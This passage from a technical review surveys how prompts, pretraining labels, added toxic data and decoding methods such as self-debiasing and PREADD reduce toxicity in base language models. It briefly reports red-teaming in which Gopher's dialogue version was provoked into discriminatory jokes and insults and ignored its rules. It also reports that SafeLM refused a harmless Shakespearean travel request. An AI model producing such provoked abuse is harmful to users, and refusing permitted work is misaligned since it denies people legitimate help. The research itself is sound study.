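The version with conversations also changed how each test prompt was presented. According to an appendix, each prompt was placed in a further exchange, in which the human asks for help completing a sentence "to say something non-toxic" and the assistant agrees, announces a "non-harmful completion" and repeats the opening of the sentence. The base models without the conversations received only the prompt. The experiment therefore combines fourteen demonstrations, an explicit request and the first words of a compliant answer, and it cannot show how much each contributed. It does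 show that a large base model can become less toxic even when the prompt mentions toxicity in order to rule it out, unlike OPT-6.7B with its negative instruction.

Askell and colleagues also found a measurement problem. A model with the conversations in its context would often finish the sentence and then write the human's next turn, typically a cheerful thank-you. On toxic prompts, this extra text lowered the toxicity scores by more than the conversations did, so the researchers stopped the model from generating the label that opens the human's turn. Any test of a dialogue prompt needs a similar precaution, because otherwise the scores partly reflect how often the model adds thanks.

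They write that methods designed to reduce toxicity, such as training on non-toxic text or filtering the output, can lower the scores much more than their prompt, which they recommend as a baseline.

A prompt of 4,600 words also takes up a good part of the context window every time the model runs. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to predict text without the conversations as the original model predicts it with them. If $C$ is the conversations, $X$ a piece of text, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the quantity to minimise is

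$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In practice, the 52-billion-parameter model read the conversations followed by a mixture of general text and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers stored its 50 most likely tokens at every position, with their probabilities, and trained models of all sizes to match them. The distilled models, which still received the request for a non-toxic completion, were about as non-toxic as those with the full prompt once the models were large enough. People who chatted with both kinds slightly preferred the full prompt, in about 53% of comparisons. Distillation is cheaper to run, but it changes the weights, so it no longer leaves the base model as it was.

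### Gopher as a conversationalist

Rae and colleagues did something similar with Gopher at about the same time. Their prompt of roughly 800 tokens describes an assistant that is "respectful, polite and inclusive", followed by a single sample conversation. This conversation does include some awkward moments. The assistant declines to give an opinion when asked whether one American president is better than another, and it gives a neutral answer when the user offers an analogy that invites a sexist one.

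For the toxicity test, Rae and colleagues took 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and presented them as the user's words. The models wrote 25 replies to each. With the dialogue prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards it fell slightly, except on the most toxic quarter of the questions. The two tests differ, since one uses whole questions and the other uses half-sentences, but Rae and colleagues point out that Askell and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and a different classifier, which makes it more credible.

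The dialogue prompt alone also did surprisingly well compared with adding further training. Rae and colleagues trained a copy of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and gave both versions the same prompt. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred the trained version's replies half the time. The raters judged general quality, so the result does not show that training left toxicity unchanged.

A user who wants toxic replies can still get them. In a parallel study that Rae and colleagues describe, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write questions that would provoke its dialogue version. The dialogue version recited discriminatory jokes and insulted the user. One reply began with a note in brackets, "Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues", and then discussed them. A base model can apparently represent a rule well enough to mention it and still predict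 that the next speaker will break it.

### Why examples may succeed where an order fails

If a base model infers what kind of document it is continuing, several pages of courteous questions and answers give it much more evidence than a one-sentence instruction to be polite, which could appear in many kinds of document. The examples don't need to mention politeness.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that a document can only be a helpful conversation or a hostile comment thread, and that the two are equally likely at first. The odds of a helpful conversation, given a prefix and a prompt, are then

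$$\text{odds}=\frac{P(\text{prefix}\mid\text{helpful})}{P(\text{prefix}\mid\text{hostile})}\times\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{helpful},\text{prefix})}{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{hostile},\text{prefix})}$$

Suppose the prompt is an insult that is 50 times as likely in a comment thread as in a helpful conversation. If a polite request is 3 times as likely in the helpful conversation, adding it makes the odds of a helpful conversation 3/50, or a chance of only about 6%. If two example exchanges replace the request, and each is 30 times as likely in the helpful conversation, the odds become 900/50, or 18, which is a chance of about 95%. A disclaimer like the one given to OPT-6.7B may even be less likely in a helpful conversation than in a comment thread.

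This account also fits the finding that the effect depends on model size. A small model may not connect the fourteen conversations with the sentence it has to complete, while a larger one makes better use of distant text. Askell and colleagues found that their prompt helped large models pick the less harmful of two answers, although it contains no example of resisting a harmful request. The models can hardly have copied that behaviour from the prompt, and seem to have predicted what the kind of assistant it shows would write.

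*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) reports that OPT-6.7B, the same base model that grew more toxic after a negative instruction, became less toxic when its prompt included examples of safe replies to unsafe remarks. Any safe examples reduced toxicity substantially, though examples similar to the conversation at hand worked best, and human judges found no loss in other qualities. One test question asks whether Black people are genetically inferior. Without examples, OPT-6.7B denied it and then claimed that its study of genetics led to that conclusion. With examples, it replied that it is wrong to think of anyone as inferior. The experiments with safe examples and with the negative instruction used different tasks, and their scores are not comparable.

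### Three examples and a set of rules

By 2023, researchers were asking whether a good enough prompt could replace instruction tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, started by measuring what tuning changes. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 queries, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat version produced. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as greetings and list numbers, but they also included words like "cannot" and "sorry".

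In one sense, this makes tuning superficial. But the base model was given the chat version's answer up to that point, and almost any language model would harmlessly continue an answer that began with an apology and a refusal. A few early tokens can decide whether the whole answer is harmful. This is encouraging for anyone writing prompts, because it suggests that a prefix only has to change those few tokens.

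Lin and colleagues' prefix, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long. It introduces a list of conversations with a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, sets out rules, and gives three sample queries with carefully written answers. One rule forbids racist, sexist, toxic and other harmful content. In one sample, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

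To test safety, they sent the models 200 harmful queries and had ChatGPT rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with only a template marking the query and the answer, 1.97 with ordinary examples in a plain style, and 4.29 with URIAL. Adding five more examples, one of them about safety, raised its score to 4.97 but made its answers somewhat less helpful. The official chat version scored 5.00. Mistral 7B scored 4.92 with URIAL, compared with 4.75 for its instruction-tuned version.

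A large model's prompt does not need to include an example refusal. Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 with the rules and one example, a harmless query about renewable energy, compared with 1.50 for the template alone. Either the rules accounted for most of the improvement, or a single polite answer was enough to establish what kind of assistant was writing.

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested base Llama 2 models on 100 of the harmful queries with the rules alone, the three examples alone, both, or neither. GPT-4o rated the answers on the same scale. The scores below are for prompts with headings that mark each query and answer.

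| Prompt contains | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Rules | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Rules and examples | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

Examples made models safer than rules did at every size, and the smallest model with examples was safer than the largest with rules. The rules alone still helped a great deal, especially in larger models, even though they include a ban on toxic content. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming toxicity always backfires. Unlike the sentence given to OPT-6.7B, the URIAL rules describe the text as conversations with a well-behaved assistant before they forbid anything, so they also identify a kind of document. Llama 2's training data may also have contained more text in which one person gives instructions and another follows them.

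However, when Huang and colleagues removed the headings, Llama 2 70B with rules alone averaged only eight words per answer, and its safety score fell from 4.43 to 1.55. With examples alone, the same model scored 4.99 without the headings, while Llama 2 7B fell from 4.75 to 4.17. Using the rules and examples together brought the 7B model to 5.00. Adding rules to the examples also made the two smaller models slightly less helpful.

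These safety scores are judges' ratings of answers to harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and don't measure toxicity. A polite refusal earns full marks, but the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts contain no such request to refuse. The ratings also vary with the judge and the choice of queries. Llama 2 7B with the full URIAL prompt scored 4.29 in the original study and 4.97 in the later one.

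*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) helps show how much of the effect comes from style. The researchers altered the examples in URIAL and measured the general quality of the answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. On the first turn, Mistral 7B scored 6.52 with no examples and 6.99 with all three. It still scored 6.94 with only the sample answers, but 5.90 with only the queries. Pairing the queries with answers from unrelated kinds of task, in the wrong style, lowered the score to 4.13. The model evidently takes its style from the sample answers.

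The match with tuned models was also less general than the first results suggested. Across both turns, Llama 3 8B scored 5.75 with URIAL and 7.86 after official tuning, and GPT-4's base model scored 6.50, compared with 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4. Adding examples raised scores until they levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. With temperature 0 and a repetition penalty, Mistral 7B without any examples came within 0.4 points of its URIAL score, so decoding settings may account for some of the improvement credited to such prompts.

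Performance was weakest in the second turn of a conversation, where the base GPT-4's score dropped from 7.96 to 5.04. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the example conversations in URIAL all end after one answer. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, and the other two studies used only single-turn harmful queries, so it remains unclear whether a base model that politely declines a harmful request would decline again if the user insisted.

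## How pretraining data affects later control

A base model's response to a prefix depends on its training data, so researchers have tested whether labelling the toxic text in that data, or even adding more, makes prompts and other interventions work better. A related problem is that many recent base models may have been trained on conversations with AI assistants, and so have learned some of what instruction tuning teaches.

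### Labelling text by toxicity

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on text in which some samples began with a statement of how toxic they were. They split a corpus of 339 billion tokens, mostly web pages, into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API. They classed the 4% of samples that scored 0.5 or more as toxic and added a toxic label to nine in ten of these. Samples that scored below 0.1, about a third of the corpus, were eligible for a non-toxic label. They left the samples in between unchanged.

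The researchers tested two kinds of label, called MEDA and INST. MEDA puts a number before the sample, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". INST uses one of three sentences, such as "This is a non-toxic post" or an instruction to complete the text "in a respectable manner". At test time, the researchers put the non-toxic label before every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. They tried both methods on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and INST on a model with 8.3 billion. For comparison, they trained other models on a filtered corpus with non-toxic samples in place of the toxic ones.

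The table gives toxicity probabilities for the models that trained on 150 million samples.

| Training text | 1.3B, no label in prompt | 1.3B, non-toxic label | 8.3B, no label in prompt | 8.3B, non-toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | not tested | 35% | not tested |
| Filtered | 31% | not tested | 28% | not tested |
| MEDA | 34% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| INST | 34% | 14% | 30% | 11% |

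The paper's headline figure for INST, a toxicity reduction of up to 61%, is an average over four combinations of model size and amount of training text. MEDA averaged 54%, and INST reached 69.5% in the largest model. Without the label in the prompt, INST models were only slightly less toxic than ordinary ones, and filtering reduced toxicity more. Labelling therefore helps mainly by providing a prefix that reduces toxicity when added to the prompt.

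This is surprising because "This is a non-toxic post" is a negative instruction that names toxicity. When Wang and colleagues tried a negative prefix on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share of toxic texts tripled. Prabhumoye and colleagues say that model had the same size and pretraining data as theirs. But this is not a controlled comparison, because the two experiments differed in wording and in the prompts that followed, and nobody gave the INST label to the ordinary models. The labels do change the statistics that a model learns, though. In the earlier invented example, a disclaimer was twice as common before toxic documents as before harmless ones. In the INST corpus, the non-toxic label precedes 90% of the samples that score below 0.1 and none of the others, so a model that predicts well should treat it as strong evidence of harmless text.

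The label also has to appear often enough in the pretraining data. When only 11% of the eligible samples carried the non-toxic INST label, INST reduced toxicity probability by 27% in the 357-million-parameter model and by 51% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 60% and 64% at the full rate. A version of MEDA that used exact scores, such as 0.67, reduced it by only 7%, perhaps because each score appeared too rarely for the model to learn from it.

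Other abilities changed little. Average accuracy on five standard language tasks went from 54.4% to 53.7% in the 1.3-billion-parameter INST model and from 64.9% to 65.3% in the largest. The largest model also got better at recognising offensive text, with its score rising from 54.7 to 61.7, where guessing gives 50. Filtering gave a similar score of 61.0, so the improvement may not be due to the labels. A weakness of the toxicity results is that Perspective API supplied both the training labels and the test scores. The models learned to follow that classifier's ratings, including its mistakes about dialect and minorities.

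### Other labels, and when to add them

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled single sentences instead of long samples. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on the sentence's toxicity score. Given only the "good" marker as a prompt, the model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Adding the markers only in further training, after ordinary pretraining, was much less effective.

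A label can reduce toxic output without mentioning toxicity. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without one. Starting a text with "en.wikipedia.org" then made toxic output several times less likely than in an ordinary model with no prefix. The same prefix also reduced toxicity in an ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model, though by less. This fits the idea that a base model responds best to a prefix that identifies a kind of document. However, the researchers tested the prefix only without a further prompt, and CTRL's Wikipedia code lost most of its advantage once a few words of context followed it.

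More recent work targets harmful requests as well as rude text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote much of the unsafe web text as explanations of why it was harmful, and turned the worst of it into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses. They also inserted a special tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. Unlike the INST label, this tag never appears in the prompt. Instead, a decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the tag.

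In a test where base models were given the opening of a harmful text, an ordinary model completed it 44% of the time and the safety-trained model 11%. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, adding the tag late worked much less well than using it from pretraining onward. After instruction tuning and some further training on mathematics, models trained with the tag since pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only during instruction tuning.

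The best time to start safety interventions depends on how the model will generate text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size with the rewritten text, refusals and tags. They introduced this data either from the beginning or after the first 20% or 60% of training, which used only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the two later starts produced the safest base models. SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the beginning, which also made it easier for simple classifiers to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's activations. Models that started later saw less safety data, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of timing and quantity, but more safety data did not always make the models safer.

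Such training can make a model too cautious. Maini and colleagues found no such effect on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, but a later paper, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), reports that SafeLM refused to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. *Beyond Safe Data* instead proposes adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut harmful completions by its base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second version. The gains are hard to compare with SafeLM's because the paper's ordinary model was already much safer than SafeLM's ordinary counterpart.

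The effect of any label in the prompt still depends on the rest of the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that an ordinary model has to infer the source of a text from the text itself, so whoever writes the text can change that inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may outweigh a polite label.

The language model Mancelle-3B receives descriptions of the coming text through a separate channel, which the text cannot alter. The channel has 844 features, such as topics and styles, and each can be marked as present or absent. Mancelle-3B was easier to control than an instruction-tuned Pythia of similar size and resisted prompts designed to override the control. Mancelle-3B had also been instruction-tuned before this comparison, so the result does not show how well the channel works in a pure base model.

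### Adding toxic text

If labels help because they teach a model to tell toxic text from other text, more toxic text might help too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers combined a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

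Their reasoning starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept $i$ with direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, they define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction in the model's activations is perpendicular to those of all other concepts, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Pushing the activations along an entangled direction also changes another concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement to the usual level of about 0.8. Toxicity could be one of these rare concepts in a model trained on clean text.

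Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, to recognise toxic statements from ToxiGen. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data in the pretraining data than with none. But more heads had particularly high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

The researchers tested both prompting and steering. The prompt included the instruction "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". Steering shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. The table shows the toxicity of outputs on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss (log perplexity) on ordinary web text.

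| Intervention | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The same request nearly halved the toxicity of the model trained with added 4chan posts but had no effect on the model trained only on clean data. With the request, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean-data model, so the request did more than cancel the effect of the added posts. This may be because a formal request for respectful text is a much stronger clue for a model that has learned two sharply different kinds of writing. On ToxiGen prompts, the request reduced toxicity in both models, but more in the 4chan model (from 49.5 to 29.1) than in the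 clean-data model (from 41.4 to 32.1).

The 4chan model's advantage in steering depends on how much damage to fluency is acceptable. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean one, at a lower loss. At higher strengths, the advantage disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model kept a clear lead at those same settings, with 8.2 against 19.8. The lowest RealToxicityPrompts score, 7.1, came with a perplexity of about 25, nearly twice the original.

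Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan data made up 10% of the mixture. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. Capability hardly changed, and average accuracy on eight tasks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8% when the amount of training was equal. Guessing would score 25%, so these small models had little ability for the 4chan data to reduce. At the recommended 10%, accuracy on one task, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell noticeably, from 58% to 50%.

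Li and colleagues also tried MEDA and INST, which worked well on ToxiGen but lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts only to 28.3 and 30.1. However, they describe MEDA as using the actual score in the label, the version Prabhumoye and colleagues had found to be weak.

No one seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model. The closest evidence comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter models, which were trained on far more text. When Maini and colleagues kept only the safest web pages, compliance with harmful requests after later training rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Sam and colleagues likewise found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. Both results suggest that a model benefits from some exposure to harmful material, but they concern harmful requests, and the safer models were trained on rewritten versions of the material, not the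 raw text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) supports the opposite approach. It identifies the tokens in training data that contribute most to toxicity and suppresses their influence during training, which made output up to ten times less toxic. That may be the better choice for a base model that will be used without any intervention, since the 4chan model was about 50% more toxic than the clean one before any intervention.

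### Refusals by base models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what data their models were trained on. They don't know this for most published base models, some of which behave rather like assistants. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 7B, with simple headings for the user and the assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have missed some, and small edits to the prompt can change the rates a lot. *SafeEvo* (2026) reported a similar range of refusal rates, 15% to 48%, with other harmful queries.

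These models may have refused because their pretraining data included ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, say they used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixed in instruction data. Google says it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe output. Neither statement proves where the refusals came from, and Qwen 1.5's developers had not disclosed its data in the same detail.

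But LLaMA 7B also refused about half of the requests, and its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer models often sounded like a chatbot's. Pythia-12B, trained on a public corpus called the Pile, refused 13%. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that the Pile predates any meaningful quantity of assistant transcripts. Pythia refused every harmful request when given an opening line describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of its replies merely claimed not to understand. One commenter found such refusals unsurprising, since assistants often decline instructions, especially harmful ones. Another agreed, and added that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous behaviour from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

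A model can produce refusals without having been trained on assistant-style text, but such text could well make them more frequent and more fluent. It is often impossible to establish how much of it a model was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that a model's weights may be available when its training data is not. For recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cannot rule out training on the output of other language models. By contrast, OLMo 2's training corpus is public and does contain assistant transcripts.

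"Without instruction tuning" means that developers added no separate stage of training after pretraining, but the pretraining text may still have included instructions with good answers. If a newer base model obeys a request for polite text where OPT-6.7B did not, the reason could be its size, better training or thousands of examples of that behaviour in its pretraining data. This uncertainty affects some of the results with example conversations less than others. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, so ChatGPT transcripts cannot explain its high safety scores with URIAL. That explanation cannot be ruled out for Mistral 7B's even higher score.

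Some developers have begun to release separate base models with and without instruction data, which is typically added in the later phases of pretraining, according to VentureBeat. When the US company Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, it published two versions. One was the usual base model, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The other, TrueBase, was an earlier checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Giving both the same prompts would be one way to estimate the effect of the instruction data, although the later checkpoint was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens.

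## Describing toxicity to the model and subtracting its effect

Most people who use a base model cannot change its pretraining data, but they can use what the model learned from it. In 2021, Schick and colleagues found that large models can often tell whether a text is toxic, without any training for the task. They built a decoding method on this ability. It puts a toxic prefix before the prompt, checks which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real continuation. PREADD, by Pei and colleagues, does much the same with a different formula. It reduced toxicity in OPT-6.7B, the model that became more toxic when told not to be.

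### Self-diagnosis

Schick and colleagues call a model's ability to judge text in this way self-diagnosis. To test it, they put a text in quotation marks and added a question, such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", followed by "Answer:". They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

$$P(\text{attribute}\mid\text{text})=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

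They asked about six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For toxicity, they asked whether the text contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". For each attribute, they used the 10,000 GPT-2-generated texts with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.

The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective API 72.7% of the time on average. The largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that learned by filling gaps in text, agreed 87.3% of the time. Perspective API makes mistakes, however, and the test mostly leaves out texts from the middle of the scale, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Still, GPT2-XL's answers about toxicity correlated with Perspective API's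 scores at 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues had found for human ratings of a small sample.

Nearly all the models did much worse when the prompt left out the words "Question:" and "Answer:". When the question only mentioned "toxic language" without describing it, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

A model can generate several continuations of a prompt and discard those it classifies as toxic, but this wastes computation and fails on prompts that the model always continues with abuse.

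### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues' alternative, self-debiasing, acts on each word before the model writes it. The model processes the text so far twice, once as it is and once after a toxic prefix, such as "The following text contains a threat:". For every possible next word $w$, the method takes the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta(w)=P(w\mid\text{prompt})-P(w\mid\text{prefix, prompt})$$

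The difference is negative if the prefix makes the word more likely. The word's new probability is then proportional to

$$P(w\mid\text{prompt})\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta(w)\ge 0\\ \max(0.01,\;e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}) & \text{if }\Delta(w)<0\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The lower limit of 0.01 keeps a word's probability from reaching zero, which would make perplexity infinite if that word appeared in the test text. To suppress several attributes at once, the method uses a separate prefix for each and takes the most negative difference.

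Suppose the prompt is "The driver was" and only three words can follow. "Late" has a probability of 0.60, "tired" 0.30 and "stupid" 0.10. After the toxic prefix, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Only "stupid" has become more likely, and its original probability minus its new one is −0.20. At $\lambda=10$, its original probability is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, which reduces it from 0.10 to 0.0135. The three probabilities then add up to 0.9135, and dividing by that total gives "stupid" a final probability of about 1.5%.

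Schick and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on the 1,225 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, suppressing all six attributes at once. The model continued each prompt for 20 tokens, searching for likely sequences instead of sampling randomly. The table shows the share of continuations with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, the equivalent share averaged over all six attributes, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

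| GPT2-XL | Toxic | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Banned words | 44.5% | 27.2% | not reported |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

The weakest setting reduced the average about as much as a list of 403 banned words did, and it barely changed perplexity. The strongest setting cut the average by more than half. Combining self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$ with the banned words brought the average down to 22.2%, and combining it with the further training brought it down to 25.0%. Replacing the descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "racist" worked less well. Keywords at $\lambda=100$ gave an average of 22.3%, which is worse than full descriptions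 at $\lambda=50$.

For 100 of the prompts, crowdworkers also judged 39.0% of the unmodified model's continuations toxic, compared with 19.7% at $\lambda=100$. Perspective API's figures for the same texts were much higher, 69.0% and 31.0%, but the relative drop was about the same. The crowdworkers found the $\lambda=100$ continuations slightly more fluent and coherent, despite the modified model's higher perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

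Schick and colleagues also applied the method to pairs of sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are. An unbiased model would prefer the more stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. Self-debiasing lowered the rate for RoBERTa-large, another gap-filling model, from 65.5% to 58.8%, while two BERT models improved by only 3 to 4 points. RoBERTa's training data included much more web text, and Schick and colleagues suspect that exposure to biased text made it better at recognising bias. Li and colleagues' results with 4chan posts four years later fit this explanation.

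*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) also supports the method, though only for social bias. It found the method to be the strongest of the techniques compared, with little harm to language modelling.

### PREADD

PREADD starts from ordinary prompting. Putting a prefix before a prompt changes the log-probability of each word by

$$d(w)=\log P(w\mid\text{prefix, prompt})-\log P(w\mid\text{prompt})$$

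Pei and colleagues multiply this change by a number $\alpha$ and add the result to the original log-probability. Converted back to probabilities, this gives

$$P_{\text{PREADD}}(w)\propto P(w\mid\text{prefix, prompt})^{\alpha}\,P(w\mid\text{prompt})^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0$ the prefix has no effect, $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary prompting, and higher values strengthen its effect. In the film-review test, $\alpha=2$ produced the requested sentiment in 62% to 63% of cases, compared with 31% to 37% for ordinary prompting with the same prefixes. To suppress toxicity, Pei and colleagues use a toxic prefix with $\alpha=-1$, which changes each log-probability by the same amount as the prefix normally would, but in the opposite direction.

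In the driver example, the weight of "stupid" is 0.10² / 0.30 = 0.033. "Late" gets 0.60² / 0.50 = 0.72 and "tired" gets 0.30² / 0.20 = 0.45. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.203, gives the last column of this table.

| Word | Prompt alone | After toxic prefix | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | PREADD, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| "late" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.657 | 0.598 |
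| "tired" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.328 | 0.374 |

Self-debiasing keeps the harmless words in the same proportion, so "late" stays exactly twice as likely as "tired". PREADD makes "tired" more likely relative to "late", because the toxic prefix reduced the probability of "tired" by a larger proportion.

Self-debiasing and PREADD also treat rare words differently, because self-debiasing uses the difference between a word's probabilities with and without the prefix, while PREADD uses their ratio. If the prefix raises the probability of a rare insult from 0.001 to 0.01, self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$ lowers the insult's original probability by only about 9%, while PREADD lowers it by about 90%. This may be why self-debiasing needs such high values of $\lambda$ to have a large effect.

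If the prompt already makes an insult almost certain, neither method can lower its probability much. Suppose the toxic prefix only raises the insult's probability from 95% to 97%, and one harmless word has the remaining probability. The insult then still has a probability of 94% under self-debiasing at $\lambda=10$ and 92% under PREADD. Something like this probably happened in one of Schick and colleagues' examples, where the prompt quotes a man threatening a woman in a police report. GPT2-XL wrote the same death threat three times over, with or without self-debiasing.

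For toxicity, Pei and colleagues tested two kinds of prefix. The static prefix is their negative instruction with the negations removed. The dynamic prefix is a real toxic sentence, chosen for each prompt from a bank of 1,000 by similarity of meaning. The table gives mean toxicity for OPT-6.7B, with output perplexity in brackets.

| Method | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.152 (49.9) | 0.375 (62.9) |
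| PREADD, static prefix | 0.134 (51.7) | 0.299 (69.1) |
| PREADD, dynamic prefix | 0.122 (56.6) | 0.326 (75.5) |

Subtracting the description lowered toxicity by 12% on random prompts and 20% on toxic ones, whereas the negative instruction raised it on both. The dynamic prefix did better than the static one on random prompts but worse on toxic ones. On GPT-J-6B it did better on toxic prompts too, scoring 0.240 compared with 0.269 for the static prefix and 0.301 for the unmodified model, so it is unclear which prefix is better. FUDGE, which relies on a separately trained classifier, scored 0.128 on random prompts and 0.355 on toxic ones with OPT-6.7B.

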